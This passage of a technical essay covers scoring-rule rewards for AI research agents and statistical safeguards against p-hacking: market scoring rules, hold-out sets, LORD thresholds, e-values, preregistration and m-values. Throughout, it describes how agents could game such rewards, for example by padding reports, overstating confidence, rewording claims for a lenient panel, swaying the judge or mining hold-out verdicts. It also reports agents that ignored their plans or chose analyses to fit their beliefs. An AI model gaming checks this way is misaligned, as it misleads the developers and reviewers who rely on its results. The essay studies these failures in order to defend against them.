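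Rewarding calibration doesn't solve this either. As *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out, a forecaster that always gives the base rate can have a calibration error of zero. If 10% of the hypotheses in a field are true, an agent can be perfectly calibrated by saying "10%" every time, without knowing anything about any individual hypothesis.

### Paying for what the agent adds

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the highest average payment for reporting its real belief. The logarithmic rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If an agent believes a claim with probability *p* and reports *q*, it expects:

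*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this expression is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero when *q* = *p*, so an honest report scores highest on average. But the rule still favours safe questions, because an honest report averages −0.67 for a claim believed at 60% and −0.06 for one believed at 99%.

The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule corrects this by comparing each report with the one before it. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, lets anyone change the current probability, and pays them the score of their report minus the score of the previous one. For a research agent, the previous report can be the consensus, the probability that informed people or models gave the claim before the agent reported. If the consensus is *c*, the agent receives:

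- ln *q* − ln *c* if the claim is true
- ln(1 − *q*) − ln(1 − *c*) if it is false

Subtracting the consensus score changes which claims are worth reporting on. The best report for any given claim stays the same, because the agent's report can't change the consensus score.

| Consensus | Agent's belief | Report | If true | If false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 60% | +2.48 | −0.86 | +1.14 |
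| 5% | 60% | 95% | +2.94 | −2.94 | +0.59 |
| 5% | 60% | 20% | +1.39 | −0.17 | +0.76 |
| 90% | 95% | 95% | +0.05 | −0.69 | +0.02 |
| 90% | 30% | 30% | −1.10 | +1.95 | +1.03 |

The first three rows show that exaggeration and excessive caution both cost the agent money. In the fourth row, the agent agrees with nearly everyone and earns almost nothing, although its claim is very likely true. The agent therefore has a reason to look for surprising truths even without a separate reward for surprise. In the last row, it earns almost as much for doubting a popular claim as for supporting an unpopular one.

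Under Hanson's rule, the average payment for an honest report is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's belief and the consensus. AutoDiscovery uses the same kind of measure, but it gives the reward as soon as an analysis changes a model's beliefs. Hanson's rule bases the payment on what is true, so the agent loses money if the change in its beliefs came from a bug.

The rule also penalizes an agent for treating a significant result as proof. If one such result raises a claim's probability from its 1% prior to 14%, an agent that reports 95% loses 1.93 on average, while one that reports 14% gains 0.25.

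Each later agent earns only the score it adds. Suppose the first agent moves a claim from 5% to 60%, and a second lowers it to 10% after a failed replication. If the claim is false, the second agent earns 0.81 and the first loses 0.86. An agent that repeats a finding everyone already accepts earns almost nothing. Scoring this way would remove most of the reward for the redundant surprises in AutoDiscovery, provided that someone also updates the consensus on related claims.

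The payments in a chain of reports add up to the last report's score minus the first's, so the total doesn't depend on how many agents take part. For a claim with a well-judged consensus of 5%, the payer expects to spend at most 0.20, even if the agents eventually become certain of the answer. A true claim could cost 3.00, but only one such claim in 20 is true.

### Which experiments are worth running?

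The rule doesn't push an agent towards long shots in the way a reward for surprise does. Before an experiment, the agent may know no more than anyone else, so it has to consider what it is likely to learn. If it runs one test with a power of 0.8 and a significance threshold of .05, and then reports honestly whatever the result, it can expect to earn:

| Consensus before the test | Average payment |
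|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.06 |

An agent scores about four times as much for testing a hypothesis that could easily go either way as for testing a long shot, because a single test usually resolves more uncertainty. The agent still has reason to test long shots if tests require few resources or if it knows something that makes a particular one more plausible than others think. It also gets some credit for reporting a null result.

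The payment doesn't depend on whether the answer matters. An unexpected fact about the font on a chart earns as much as an equally unexpected fact about a cancer drug. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes multiplying the payments by a number that reflects the question's importance. A larger payment also gives the agent a reason to do more work to find the answer. Frankel and Kasy's model suggests basing the multiplier on how much knowing the answer would improve a decision.

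The scoring rule affects how much each surprise is rewarded. The quadratic, or Brier, rule penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Under this rule, moving a claim from 1% to 10% is as valuable as moving one from 50% to 59%. Under the logarithmic rule, the first change is worth about nine times as much as the second. A developer who mainly wants to find rare truths would probably prefer the logarithmic rule, although it also makes mistakes about very small probabilities matter more.

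### How *R* can reward false claims

Yang and Shi's score, *R*, resembles Hanson's rule because it also compares claims with what others expected. It adds 1 − π for a true claim and subtracts π for a false one, where π is the panel's calibrated prior. If the agent thinks a claim has probability *p* of being true, it expects to gain *p* − π by including it. The agent never states *p*, so *R* can't penalize it for overconfidence.

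A claim believed at 6% with a prior of 5% therefore has a positive expected score of 0.01. An agent with no limit on its number of claims could fill its report with these, and 94% would be false. A limit of ten claims doesn't solve the problem, because a mostly false list can still have a higher expected score than a mostly true one. Ten claims believed at 90% against a prior of 70% have an expected *R* of 2.0, while ten believed at 45% against a prior of 10% have an expected *R* of 3.5.

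Something similar happened in two of the six tests of the harness optimised for a judge's ratings. On NAS-Bench-201, *R* rose by 0.88 per run for Sonnet and 1.04 for GPT, although precision fell to .43 and .26. About 2.6 of the GPT agent's ten claims were true, but the panel had predicted only about 1.5. The agent's credit for true claims fell by 0.38 compared with the baseline, but *R* still rose because the panel had also doubted its many false claims, so they lowered *R* only slightly.

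Yang and Shi guard against this by requiring precision to stay at or above 80% of the baseline's. The harness optimised for a judge fails this test everywhere, and would fail even with a limit of 60%. But some verdicts depend on the exact limit. When GPT could look up 100 experimental results before making claims about NAS-Bench-201, *R* rose by 1.60 and precision fell from .69 to .50, which is 72% of the baseline. The change would count as an improvement with a limit of 70% but not 80%. The limit also requires known answers, so in ordinary research a developer could apply it only to a sample of claims that someone had checked.

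Hanson's rule doesn't guarantee high precision either, because it also rewards claims believed at 45% (0.41 each) more than those believed at 90% (0.12 each). The difference is that the agent has to put "45%" next to the claim, so a reader knows not to treat it as established. For the claim believed at 6%, the average reward is only 0.001, and the agent has to put "6%" next to it.

Rewarding only claims that the agent states at more than 50% would break the scoring rule, because the agent could gain by overstating its confidence. If the consensus is 10% and the agent believes a claim at 45%, it scores zero for reporting 45% but averages 0.40 for reporting 51%. It would gain from the same overstatement on any claim it believes at between 28% and 50%. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes a related conflict when training rewards an agent for autonomy as well as calibration.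 The developer can avoid this by scoring every report, including the doubtful ones, and deciding separately which claims to publish.

### Training with calibration rewards

Researchers already use scoring rules to train language models, though mostly on questions the model didn't choose. For problems with a checkable answer, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that this will make models overconfident, because the reward depends only on the answer and not on the probability the model assigns to it.

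One remedy is to subtract from the reward the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. Suppose a model answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time on questions where A is right in 60% of cases and B in the other 40%. With the ordinary reward, A averages 0.6 and B 0.4, so training makes A even more likely. With the new reward, A averages 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and B averages 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2, so training makes B more likely until the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%. *SanSi* (2026) shows that this follows the Brier rule. *R* subtracts the panel's probability instead of the agent's, so it doesn't move the agent's probabilities toward how often each answer is right.

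In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), according to *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), the model gives an answer and a separate confidence *q*. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. If the model is right with probability *p* and reports *p* as its confidence, its average reward is *p*², so it benefits from finding a better answer as well as from knowing how good its answer is. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

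The logarithmic rule can fail in this combination, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer and reports 60% confidence, it averages 0.60 for correctness minus a logarithmic penalty of 0.67, or -0.07. An absurd answer with zero confidence scores 0, which is better. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer averages 0.36, so the model does better by giving it.

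*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five proper scoring rules for training GPT-OSS-120B. The study used 8,041 yes-or-no questions about news events, 965 of them kept for testing. The model had access only to information from before a cutoff date, and a separate system determined the outcome from later news without access to the forecast.

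All five rules improved calibration. The logarithmic rule improved it most, reducing the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 11.0 to 4.3 percentage points. The model improved less at telling which events would happen. The probability that it rated a random event that happened above a random one that didn't rose from 72% to 74%. The answer was yes for 28.5% of the test questions. If the consensus had been 28.5% on every question, the trained model would have scored about 0.08 per question under Hanson's rule, compared with 0.04 before training.

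The experiment therefore supports scoring rules as a way to train calibration, but it can't show whether they would lead an agent to discoveries. Turtel and colleagues chose the questions and excluded those without a clear answer. Their training method also compares several forecasts for the same question and rewards those that score above the group's average. Subtracting a consensus score from each forecast's score wouldn't change the rewards, because the average would fall by the same amount. To teach an agent to look for surprising truths, a developer would have to compare attempts in which the agent chose different claims.

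### Markets on replications

A prediction market can supply both the consensus and the payments. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if a planned replication succeeds, so a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. Prediction markets have done well in other areas, including a trial Hanson cites at Hewlett-Packard, where they beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight.

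An ordinary market needs at least two people who disagree about the same claim, which is unlikely for most of the thousands of claims a research agent could produce. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* explains that a market scoring rule avoids this problem by acting as a simple scoring rule when there is one trader and as an automatic buyer and seller when there are many. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes plans for SciCast, a science and technology market with about 1,000 claims at a time, compared with about 100 in its predecessor, which covered foreign events.

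Prediction markets may not be the best source of a consensus on whether findings will replicate, since Vu and Faridani's model outperformed them. A developer could start with a model like theirs and reward agents only for improving on its predictions. An agent then wouldn't be rewarded just for noticing that a finding with a *p*-value of .049 is fragile.

A replication can also give the wrong answer, so the agent is forecasting the replication's result rather than whether the claim is true. Suppose the consensus gives a claim a 5% chance of being true, and the agent gives it 60%. If the replication has a power of 0.8 and a 5% chance of a false positive, those become 9% and 50% chances of a successful replication. The agent's average reward falls from 1.14 to 0.57. At Smaldino and McElreath's average power of 0.24, it falls to 0.07, so weak replications remove most of the reward for a real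 discovery.

Errors that the replication repeats are worse. An agent that knows the replication will reuse the same faulty code should honestly forecast success, and will probably be rewarded for a false claim. The replication has to be independent of whatever could have caused the original error.

### Who decides what others believe?

The size of the reward depends heavily on how well informed the consensus is. Yang and Shi scored the same ordinary claims from Claude Opus against different models' priors. On NAS-Bench-201, *R* was 5.15 per run with Claude Haiku's priors and 1.03 with GPT's. Most of the higher score came from Haiku's poorly informed priors, so a developer who uses a cheap model as the consensus could give large rewards for common knowledge.

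The wording of the question also affects which claims count as surprising. Yang and Shi first asked the panel only for the probability that a change helps more under some condition. For a claim that it helps less, they subtracted that probability from 100%, so the result also included the probability of no consistent difference. As a result, no true claim that a change helps less could count as surprising, and these were more than half of all true claims. Three rounds of preregistered tests with this score suggested that Claude models found more surprising truths after seeing experimental results. When Yang and Shi asked about all three outcomes, none of the four comparisons still supported that conclusion. Preregistration didn't prevent the error because the flawed score was part of what they had registered.

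An agent could exploit such weaknesses. If the panel gives "heavier cars burn more fuel" a 95% chance, an agent that is 99% sure earns about 0.02 on average. If the agent rewords the claim in technical jargon and the panel's estimate falls to 60%, the same fact earns 0.46. An agent could also look for claims the panel is too cautious about. If the panel never gives a claim less than a 2% chance, denying 1,000 absurd claims earns about 20 in total, as much as eight true discoveries at the rate in the first row of the payment table.

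Manipulating the consensus is harder in a market, because the agent has to pay to move it. An agent that pushes a true claim from 60% down to 5% and then back up gains nothing. If another trader corrects the price before the agent can, the agent loses 2.48. A developer using a panel can get some protection by rewriting every claim in a standard form, asking for the consensus before the agent presents its case, and choosing a panel at least as well informed as the agent.

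### Who decides what is true?

An agent that can influence the verdict can score up to 3.00 without discovering anything, by getting a claim with a 5% consensus marked as true. Persuading a judge or altering the test may be easier than finding a real effect. Turtel and colleagues hid the forecast from the system that decided the outcome. A research agent should also have no access to the code, data or people that will settle its claims.

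Vague claims cause a similar problem. "This trick improves training" could be true or false depending on the dataset, the measure and the size of improvement that counts. Even Yang and Shi's precise claims depend on the minimum difference that counts. On NAS-Bench-201, 24% of the possible claims are true when that minimum is 1 percentage point, 11% when it is 2 points and 6% when it is 3. The developer has to set the dataset, measure and minimum difference before anyone gives a probability. Otherwise, an agent can write a claim broad enough for a generous judge to accept.

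Some claims will take decades to settle, and others will be too expensive to test. If the developer can check only a tenth of the reports, it can choose them at random and multiply their rewards by ten. The average reward for an honest report then stays the same, but each report's reward depends more on luck.

This doesn't work if a claim's chance of being checked depends on whether it is true. Suppose every true claim gets a verdict, but half of the false ones never do because their tests "need more work". Among claims that an agent believes are 60% likely to be true, 75% of those with a verdict will be true, so the agent scores higher by reporting 75% than by reporting its real belief. The people or systems choosing which claims to check shouldn't know how the tests are going, and they have to count abandoned tests.

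### When only the top scorer wins

Scoring rules encourage honesty when an agent tries to maximise its average score. If the developer keeps only the version with the highest score, an agent can improve its chance of being kept by exaggerating its confidence. Suppose most versions estimate that a claim is 60% likely to be true, and report 60%. A version that reports 95% will outscore them whenever the claim is true, so it has a 60% chance of beating them, even though its average score is lower.

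The gamble is less attractive when versions are scored on more claims. With ten independent claims, each with a 60% chance of being true and a consensus of 5%, the version that always reports 95% beats an honest one only if at least nine are true. The chance of that is about 5%. But if many versions gamble on different claims, one may still get lucky. Comparing averages over hundreds of claims reduces this problem, as it does with careless laboratories. Making rewards proportional to scores instead of basing them on rank also reduces it.

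## How can an agent be stopped from profiting by many tries?

A scoring rule only works if the agent hasn't already seen the outcome it is forecasting. An agent that runs 20 analyses of a dataset can pick a significant one, "forecast" with 99% confidence that it will be significant on that dataset, and collect the reward every time. To prevent this, a developer can hold back the data that settle a claim, count every test, make the agent stake something on each test, fix the analysis before the data exist, or compare the reported result with others the agent could have reported.

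### Paying only for claims that hold on unseen data

The simplest safeguard works like the test set in machine learning. The agent searches one part of the data as much as it likes, then tests its chosen claim once on the rest, the hold-out set. If a claim has a prior probability of 10% and the agent needed up to 20 independent tries to get a significant result, the claim has only a 15% chance of being true. If the claim then passes the hold-out test, with a power of 0.8 and a threshold of .05, the chance rises to 73%.

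Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026), in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, built this check into DiscoPER, an agent that explores a dataset without a research question. DiscoPER can keep adjusting the code for a test on the training data, but can run it only once on the hold-out data. A claim has to be significant on both parts, and its effect on the hold-out data must be at least 60% as large as on the training data. On wildlife observations from volunteers, the agent recovered 8 of 9 patterns already known from published research, and 72.7% of its hypotheses passed. Some of those that passed could still be false, because a bias in how the data were collected can appear in both parts. For example, if volunteers take more bird photographs at weekends, both parts will show a weekend peak in birds.

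Limiting each hypothesis to one check doesn't fully protect the hold-out set either. A DiscoPER run tests up to 100 hypotheses, and every five rounds a language model reads which claims passed or failed and suggests what to explore next. The verdicts therefore leak information about the hold-out data into the search. A failed claim can also get another check if it is slightly reworded.

An extreme case shows how much an agent can learn this way. A hold-out set has 1,000 examples, with yes-or-no labels decided by coin flips. An agent submits 100 random sets of guesses and gets a score for each. It keeps the sets that scored above 50%, reverses the others and takes a majority vote. The vote will score about 60% on the hold-out set, although nothing can beat 50% on new examples. DiscoPER doesn't do this, but training an agent on hold-out verdicts would reward any strategy that works the same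 way.

A developer can avoid the problem by giving each claim its own piece of the hold-out set, but each test then has less statistical power. If 100 claims share 10,000 rows, each gets 100, and the chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two equal groups falls from nearly 100% to 17%. The developer can instead collect new data for every claim, which may take an afternoon of computing for a claim about training a model but years for a claim about a disease.

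### Training an agent to replicate research

Replication can also be the task that an agent learns. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday, a fairly small language model that directs a much larger coding agent, on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers. For each task, they removed one results figure from a paper and gave Faraday an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to reproduce it, on a smaller scale if necessary. Another coding agent acted as the judge. It saw the original figure, Faraday's code and the complete log, and it could rerun the experiment. The reward was the average of five scores:

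- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether it acted with scientific integrity

On 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, Faraday scored on average 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5, the model it was directing. The agents differed most clearly in how they got their results. For example, one paper's figure shows whether skills an agent learns while exploring a game help it with new tasks. Faraday had its agent learn the skills by exploring first, while Claude's best attempt supplied a ready-made library of the skills for the test. Falck and colleagues chose such examples because the score gaps were largest there, so the examples don't show how often such differences occur.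 Human experts preferred Faraday's work in 29 of 41 cases where the judge had strongly favored it.

This reward trains an agent to run a described experiment faithfully, but it doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. At least two of the five scores depend on agreement with the published result, so an honest agent would lose reward whenever that result was wrong. It might score 0 on those two and 1 on the other three, averaging 0.6. An agent that searched for settings that reproduced the false result could average 1.0 if the judge missed the search, and 0.8 even if the judge noticed it and gave a 0 for integrity.

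The papers in Faraday's training set are well known, and many of their results are probably sound, so this may have done little harm. It would matter more for an agent that has to judge doubtful claims. A developer could train that skill by adding claims known to be false to the training set and rewarding the agent for judging each claim correctly.

### Counting every test

An agent can test as many claims as it likes on the same data if the significance threshold is adjusted for every test. Agents sometimes attempt this correction themselves. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-Sol data from the well-known minimum wage study, it counted 26 analyses and applied a standard correction, which raised its *p*-value from .027 to .70. But when they reran it on subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, so the size of the correction varied widely between runs. On simulated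 data with no real effects, three of the four agents corrected nearly all their significant findings somewhere in the report, but none ever returned the corrected *p*-value as its headline result.

Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built a system that keeps the count in software the agent can't bypass. It controls the false discovery rate with a method called LORD, which works when hypotheses arrive one at a time. The threshold for test number *t* is:

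γ(*t*) × *W* + (α − *W*) × the sum of γ(*t* − τ) over all earlier discoveries

Here α is the highest acceptable false discovery rate, *W* is a small starting budget, and τ is the position in the sequence of each test that produced a discovery. The weights γ generally shrink over time and add up to 1. Each discovery therefore loosens the thresholds for the tests that follow, and a run of failures tightens them. Sargsyan illustrates this with five invented *p*-values, a 5% target and a starting budget of 0.5%.

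| Test | *p*-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .00009 | .00027 | Yes |
| 2 | .04784 | .00247 | No |
| 3 | .00001 | .00057 | Yes |
| 4 | .32467 | .00290 | No |
| 5 | .13846 | .00093 | No |

The second result would have passed the usual threshold of .05. The method works by limiting the sum of the thresholds. After *D* discoveries, that sum is at most *W* + (α − *W*) × *D*, which is no more than α × *D* once there is at least one discovery. A false claim's chance of passing a test is no higher than the test's threshold, so false discoveries can make up only about a fraction α of all discoveries.

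In Sargsyan's system, the only function that can test a hypothesis also updates the budget, and a program that skips the update won't compile. The system also writes the statistical test, and the language model fills in the rest. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, the false discovery rate was about 1%, compared with 41% when every test used a threshold of .05.

The count is right only if the agent can't look at the test data in other ways. Sargsyan built a sandbox where the test data files don't exist while the agent's code runs, but hasn't yet connected it to the main program. Even a perfect sandbox can't hide a public dataset that comes with a standard software library. A language model's training text may also have included information about the data.

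Strict thresholds also reduce power. A test with 80% power at a threshold of .05 has only about 20% at .00027, and would need roughly two and a half times as much data to get back to 80%.

A more awkward weakness is that an agent can pad its list of discoveries with obvious truths. If it reports 95 of them and five surprising falsehoods, its false discovery rate is an acceptable 5%, although every surprising claim is wrong. Under LORD, the obvious truths also loosen the thresholds for the surprising claims. A developer who rewards surprise would have to keep a separate budget for claims that are unlikely under the consensus view.

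### Betting against the claim being false

A hold-out test and a corrected threshold each give a yes-or-no verdict, which makes it hard to combine evidence from several studies. Glenn Shafer's 2021 paper "Testing by betting" recommends reporting evidence as the result of a bet. The researcher starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that there is no effect, at odds that would be fair if that hypothesis were right. The amount left after the study is an e-value. If there is no effect, the e-value averages at most 1, so the chance that it is 20 or more is at most one in 20.

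Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, use a formula that turns any *p*-value into an e-value:

e = κ × *p*^(κ − 1)

The researcher has to choose κ, a number between 0 and 1, before seeing the data. If κ is 0.5, a *p*-value of .01 gives an e-value of 5, .04 gives 2.5 and .25 gives 1. A *p*-value of 1 gives 0.5, so the researcher loses half the money.

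E-values from successive studies can be multiplied together. An agent that gets *p*-values of .01, .25, .04 and .04 in four replications on fresh data has e-values of 5, 1, 2.5 and 2.5, and their product is about 31. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the agent can check it after every study and stop whenever it likes. If the agent could instead run up to 20 ordinary significance tests at the 5% level and stop at the first significant result, its chance of a false positive would be 64%.

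The agent has to include its failures in the product, though. If it starts 20 separate sequences of bets on one claim and reports only the best, it can raise the error rate as much as before. Averaging the 20 final totals avoids this, since an average of e-values is also an e-value. Each study also counts for less with e-values. A *p*-value of .05 gives an e-value of only 2.2, and a single study would need a *p*-value of about .0006 to reach 20.

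Hanson's market scoring rule is closely related. When an agent raises the consensus probability of a claim from 5% to 60%, it in effect makes a bet that multiplies its money by 12 if the claim is true and by 0.42 if it is false. Under Hanson's rule, the agent's payment is the natural logarithm of that factor, which is +2.48 if the claim is true and −0.86 if it is false.

POPPER, a 2025 system by Huang and colleagues, uses e-values to test hypotheses automatically. According to Fa and Culjak, its agents design a series of tests that could falsify a hypothesis, convert the resulting *p*-values to e-values, and combine the e-values. In a comparison, it checked hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in much less time.

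Fa and Culjak see a remaining gap in POPPER because all its tests analyse existing databases. If the same bias affects three tests and each gives an e-value of 5, the product is 125, even though the tests repeated one mistake. POPPER's developers describe how an agent could reach a false positive by taking a statistical link in one type of blood cell as evidence that a gene has a regulatory role it doesn't have. Fa and Culjak argue that agents should also design new experiments to separate rival explanations, and that no result is complete without the best attempt to refute it.

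E-values can also control the false discovery rate across many claims, even when the claims are closely related. To accept *k* claims out of *K* at a target rate of α, each accepted claim needs an e-value of at least *K* / (*k*α). With ten claims and a 10% target, a single accepted claim would need an e-value of 100, but five accepted together would need only 20 each.

Madras and colleagues tried this on agents that look for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models, such as how often an image generator draws an orange cat when asked for a cat in a kitchen. Without correction, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. Spending half the budget on fresh tests and applying the e-value rule brought this down to around the 10% target, but the agents found 36% fewer real patterns on average. Madras and colleagues then designed a method that recovers some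 of this loss. It gives the part that chooses what to test next only a rough range for each e-value, which limits how much that part can adapt to lucky results.

### Charging the agent for each test

The money in an e-value is imaginary, but a developer can also charge an agent for its tests. Stephen Bates and colleagues studied a similar arrangement in drug regulation, where a company knows more than the regulator about whether its drug works. The company pays for a trial, and its payoff depends on the result. The contract should be set so that a company expects to lose money if it knows its drug is useless.

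For a research agent, the reward might be 100 points for a significant result on fresh data. With a threshold of .05, a test of a false claim earns 5 points on average, so if each test carries a fee above 5 points, an agent that repeatedly tests false claims will lose points on average. A higher fee also discourages tests of claims that are unlikely to be true. At a power of 0.8, testing a claim that the agent gives a 10% chance of being true earns 12.5 points on average. If the fee is 12.5 points, the agent should test only claims to which it gives more than a 10% chance, and the developer doesn't need to know which ones they are.

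A fee works only if the agent can end up worse off for it. An AI agent has no money, so the developer has to subtract the fee from its training reward and let the total go below zero. The developer also has to keep the agent from running the test in secret first, because it could then accept the fee only when it already knew it would win. An agent rewarded this way would rather test safe claims than surprising ones, so the developer would still have to adjust the reward for what others already believed.

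### Committing before the data exist

Preregistration offers little protection if the data already exist. An agent can run every reasonable analysis in minutes, preregister the one with the best result and then repeat it as if for the first time. It may also ignore its own plan, as Claude Code often did when Alizadeh and colleagues told it to select supporting results. Independent software therefore has to store the plan, run it on data that the agent couldn't have seen and apply the plan's decision rule.

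The problem is especially clear when researchers use a language model to classify text or answer survey questions, because they can keep changing the prompt until they get the result they want. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop their method on current models and preregister it, along with a rule for which future models qualify. They then run the final analysis on the first qualifying model to come out. They can't tune their prompts to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they preregister.

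To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models estimated how many peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the first task and 72.7% for the second.

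They also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. Seven combinations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20, the first qualifying model released. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could be as low as about 42%.

Chance may explain much of the success on the food diaries. A false effect there meant that a model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs of days. If models answered by flipping coins, 31% of attempts would reach that level, and 69% of those false effects would disappear with the next model. The protocol is meant to filter out lucky results, so it would still be working as intended. But the result is weak evidence that a prompt that systematically misleads one model won't mislead another. About a quarter of the false effects did carry over to the next model, and errors that models share through similar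 training will tend to carry over too.

For data about the world, the closest equivalent is to preregister an analysis of next year's survey or next month's measurements. This delays the result until those data arrive.

### Comparing a result with the analyses an agent could have run

When there are no new data, no count of the tests and no plan, it may still be possible to check whether a reported result is typical of what reasonable analyses of the same data produce.

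Miao and colleagues first showed why reading an agent's report isn't enough. They gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 one of two opposing beliefs about a question, such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and then reported one. On immigration, the two sides' average reported effects differed by 0.020. Among 42 human teams who had studied the same data, the gap between those with opposing views was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap. A gap of 0.008 remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures so that there was no real effect to find.

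Agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same results in the first round, but their results then diverged. One agent took a negative estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. An agent with the opposite belief got nearly the same estimate, decided that differences between countries were probably responsible, and adjusted for them. At the end, agents also tended to report results that suited their beliefs.

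Reviewers couldn't easily see this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports (86%) on four questions, and most of the human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40 (78%). The reviewers saw a summary of the reported analysis but not the other 99 analyses. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes the same problem in agents with different models and personas, which reach different but defensible conclusions from identical data.

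Miao and colleagues therefore propose the *m*-value, which places a result among all the analyses that agents tried and a reviewer passed:

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

They collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration data from agents with positive, negative and neutral views. One human team had reported a very strong negative effect with an *m*-value of .03, meaning that only about 66 of the 4,392 analyses gave a result at least as negative. Of the statistically significant results, 40% of the human ones had an *m*-value below .05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. The comparison cost about $100 in model use.

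A result with a low *m*-value is unusual, but it may still be correct. If only 2% of the analyses adjust for the factor that matters, the correct result may look extreme. A wrong result will look typical if nearly all the analyses share a mistake.

The *m*-value also depends on which agents supply the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with more extreme views would make extreme results look normal. When they repeated the experiment, Sonnet 4.6 gave much the same result, but the effect of the personas disappeared with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Newer agents may therefore need something other than opposing beliefs to make them explore the full range of analyses.

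Gunsilius and colleagues instead measure how much an agent's choice depends on the result. They rerun the agent on many random subsamples of the data and record how often it picks its original analysis again. The corrected *p*-value is the original one multiplied by λ, where

λ = how often the agent picks the analysis when its *p*-value is at least as low as the original / how often it picks it overall

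This raises the *p*-value from .0123 to about .030 for the analysis of immigration and welfare that GPT-6-Luna chose 2.42 times as often when the result looked good. The *m*-value was .23, so the result looked ordinary even though the agent had selected it for its significance.

On simulated data with no effects, the correction reduced the share of significant findings from 98% to 5.1%, but it required 640 reruns of the agent for each finding. With 240 reruns, it detected a moderate real effect 50% of the time, compared with 79% for a single test chosen in advance. In 19 of 99 cases, no rerun used the original analysis, so the correction could not be calculated. The method also relies on the agent to describe its analysis accurately.

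### What the safeguards cost and what they miss

| Safeguard | Main cost | Delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out data | Less data for each step | Almost none | Flaws in the whole dataset; leaks through repeated checks |
| New replication | New data or computing | Hours to decades | Mistakes that the replication repeats |
| Counting tests | Lower power | Almost none | Uncounted looks at the data; padding with obvious claims |
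| E-values and fees | More evidence for each claim | Until enough studies are done | A bias shared by all the studies |
| Commitment in advance | No chance to improve a poor plan | Until new data or a new model arrives | A bias that also affects the new data or model |
| Comparing analyses | About $100 per question for an *m*-value | Hours | Mistakes that most of the analyses share |

None of these safeguards removes confounding by itself. If deadly storms in the 1960s explain the apparent link between hurricanes' names and deaths, the link will also appear in a random hold-out set, pass a corrected threshold and survive a preregistered test on the same years. It would be better to test the link on years when storms had both male and female names, but someone has to think of the alternative explanation first.

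Repeating tests on flawed data can lower the share of true claims among those that pass. Suppose an agent has 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, and tests each one twice on separate parts of a dataset, with a power of 0.8 and a threshold of .05. About 64 true claims and 2 false ones pass both tests, so 97% of the claims that pass are true. If the agent's code misreads a column so that one hypothesis in ten passes every test, about 68 true claims and 92 false ones pass, and only 42% are true. A third test on the same dataset lowers that to 38%, because it removes some true claims but none of the false ones that the bug supports. Checking the code, or measuring the same thing in another way, would help more than another test.

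Some claims take too long to test directly. If an agent claims that a diet started at 30 prevents dementia at 80, a direct test takes 50 years. A developer could instead reward the agent for predicting changes in a blood marker after two years, but the marker is a proxy, and the agent could learn to propose diets that change it without preventing dementia.
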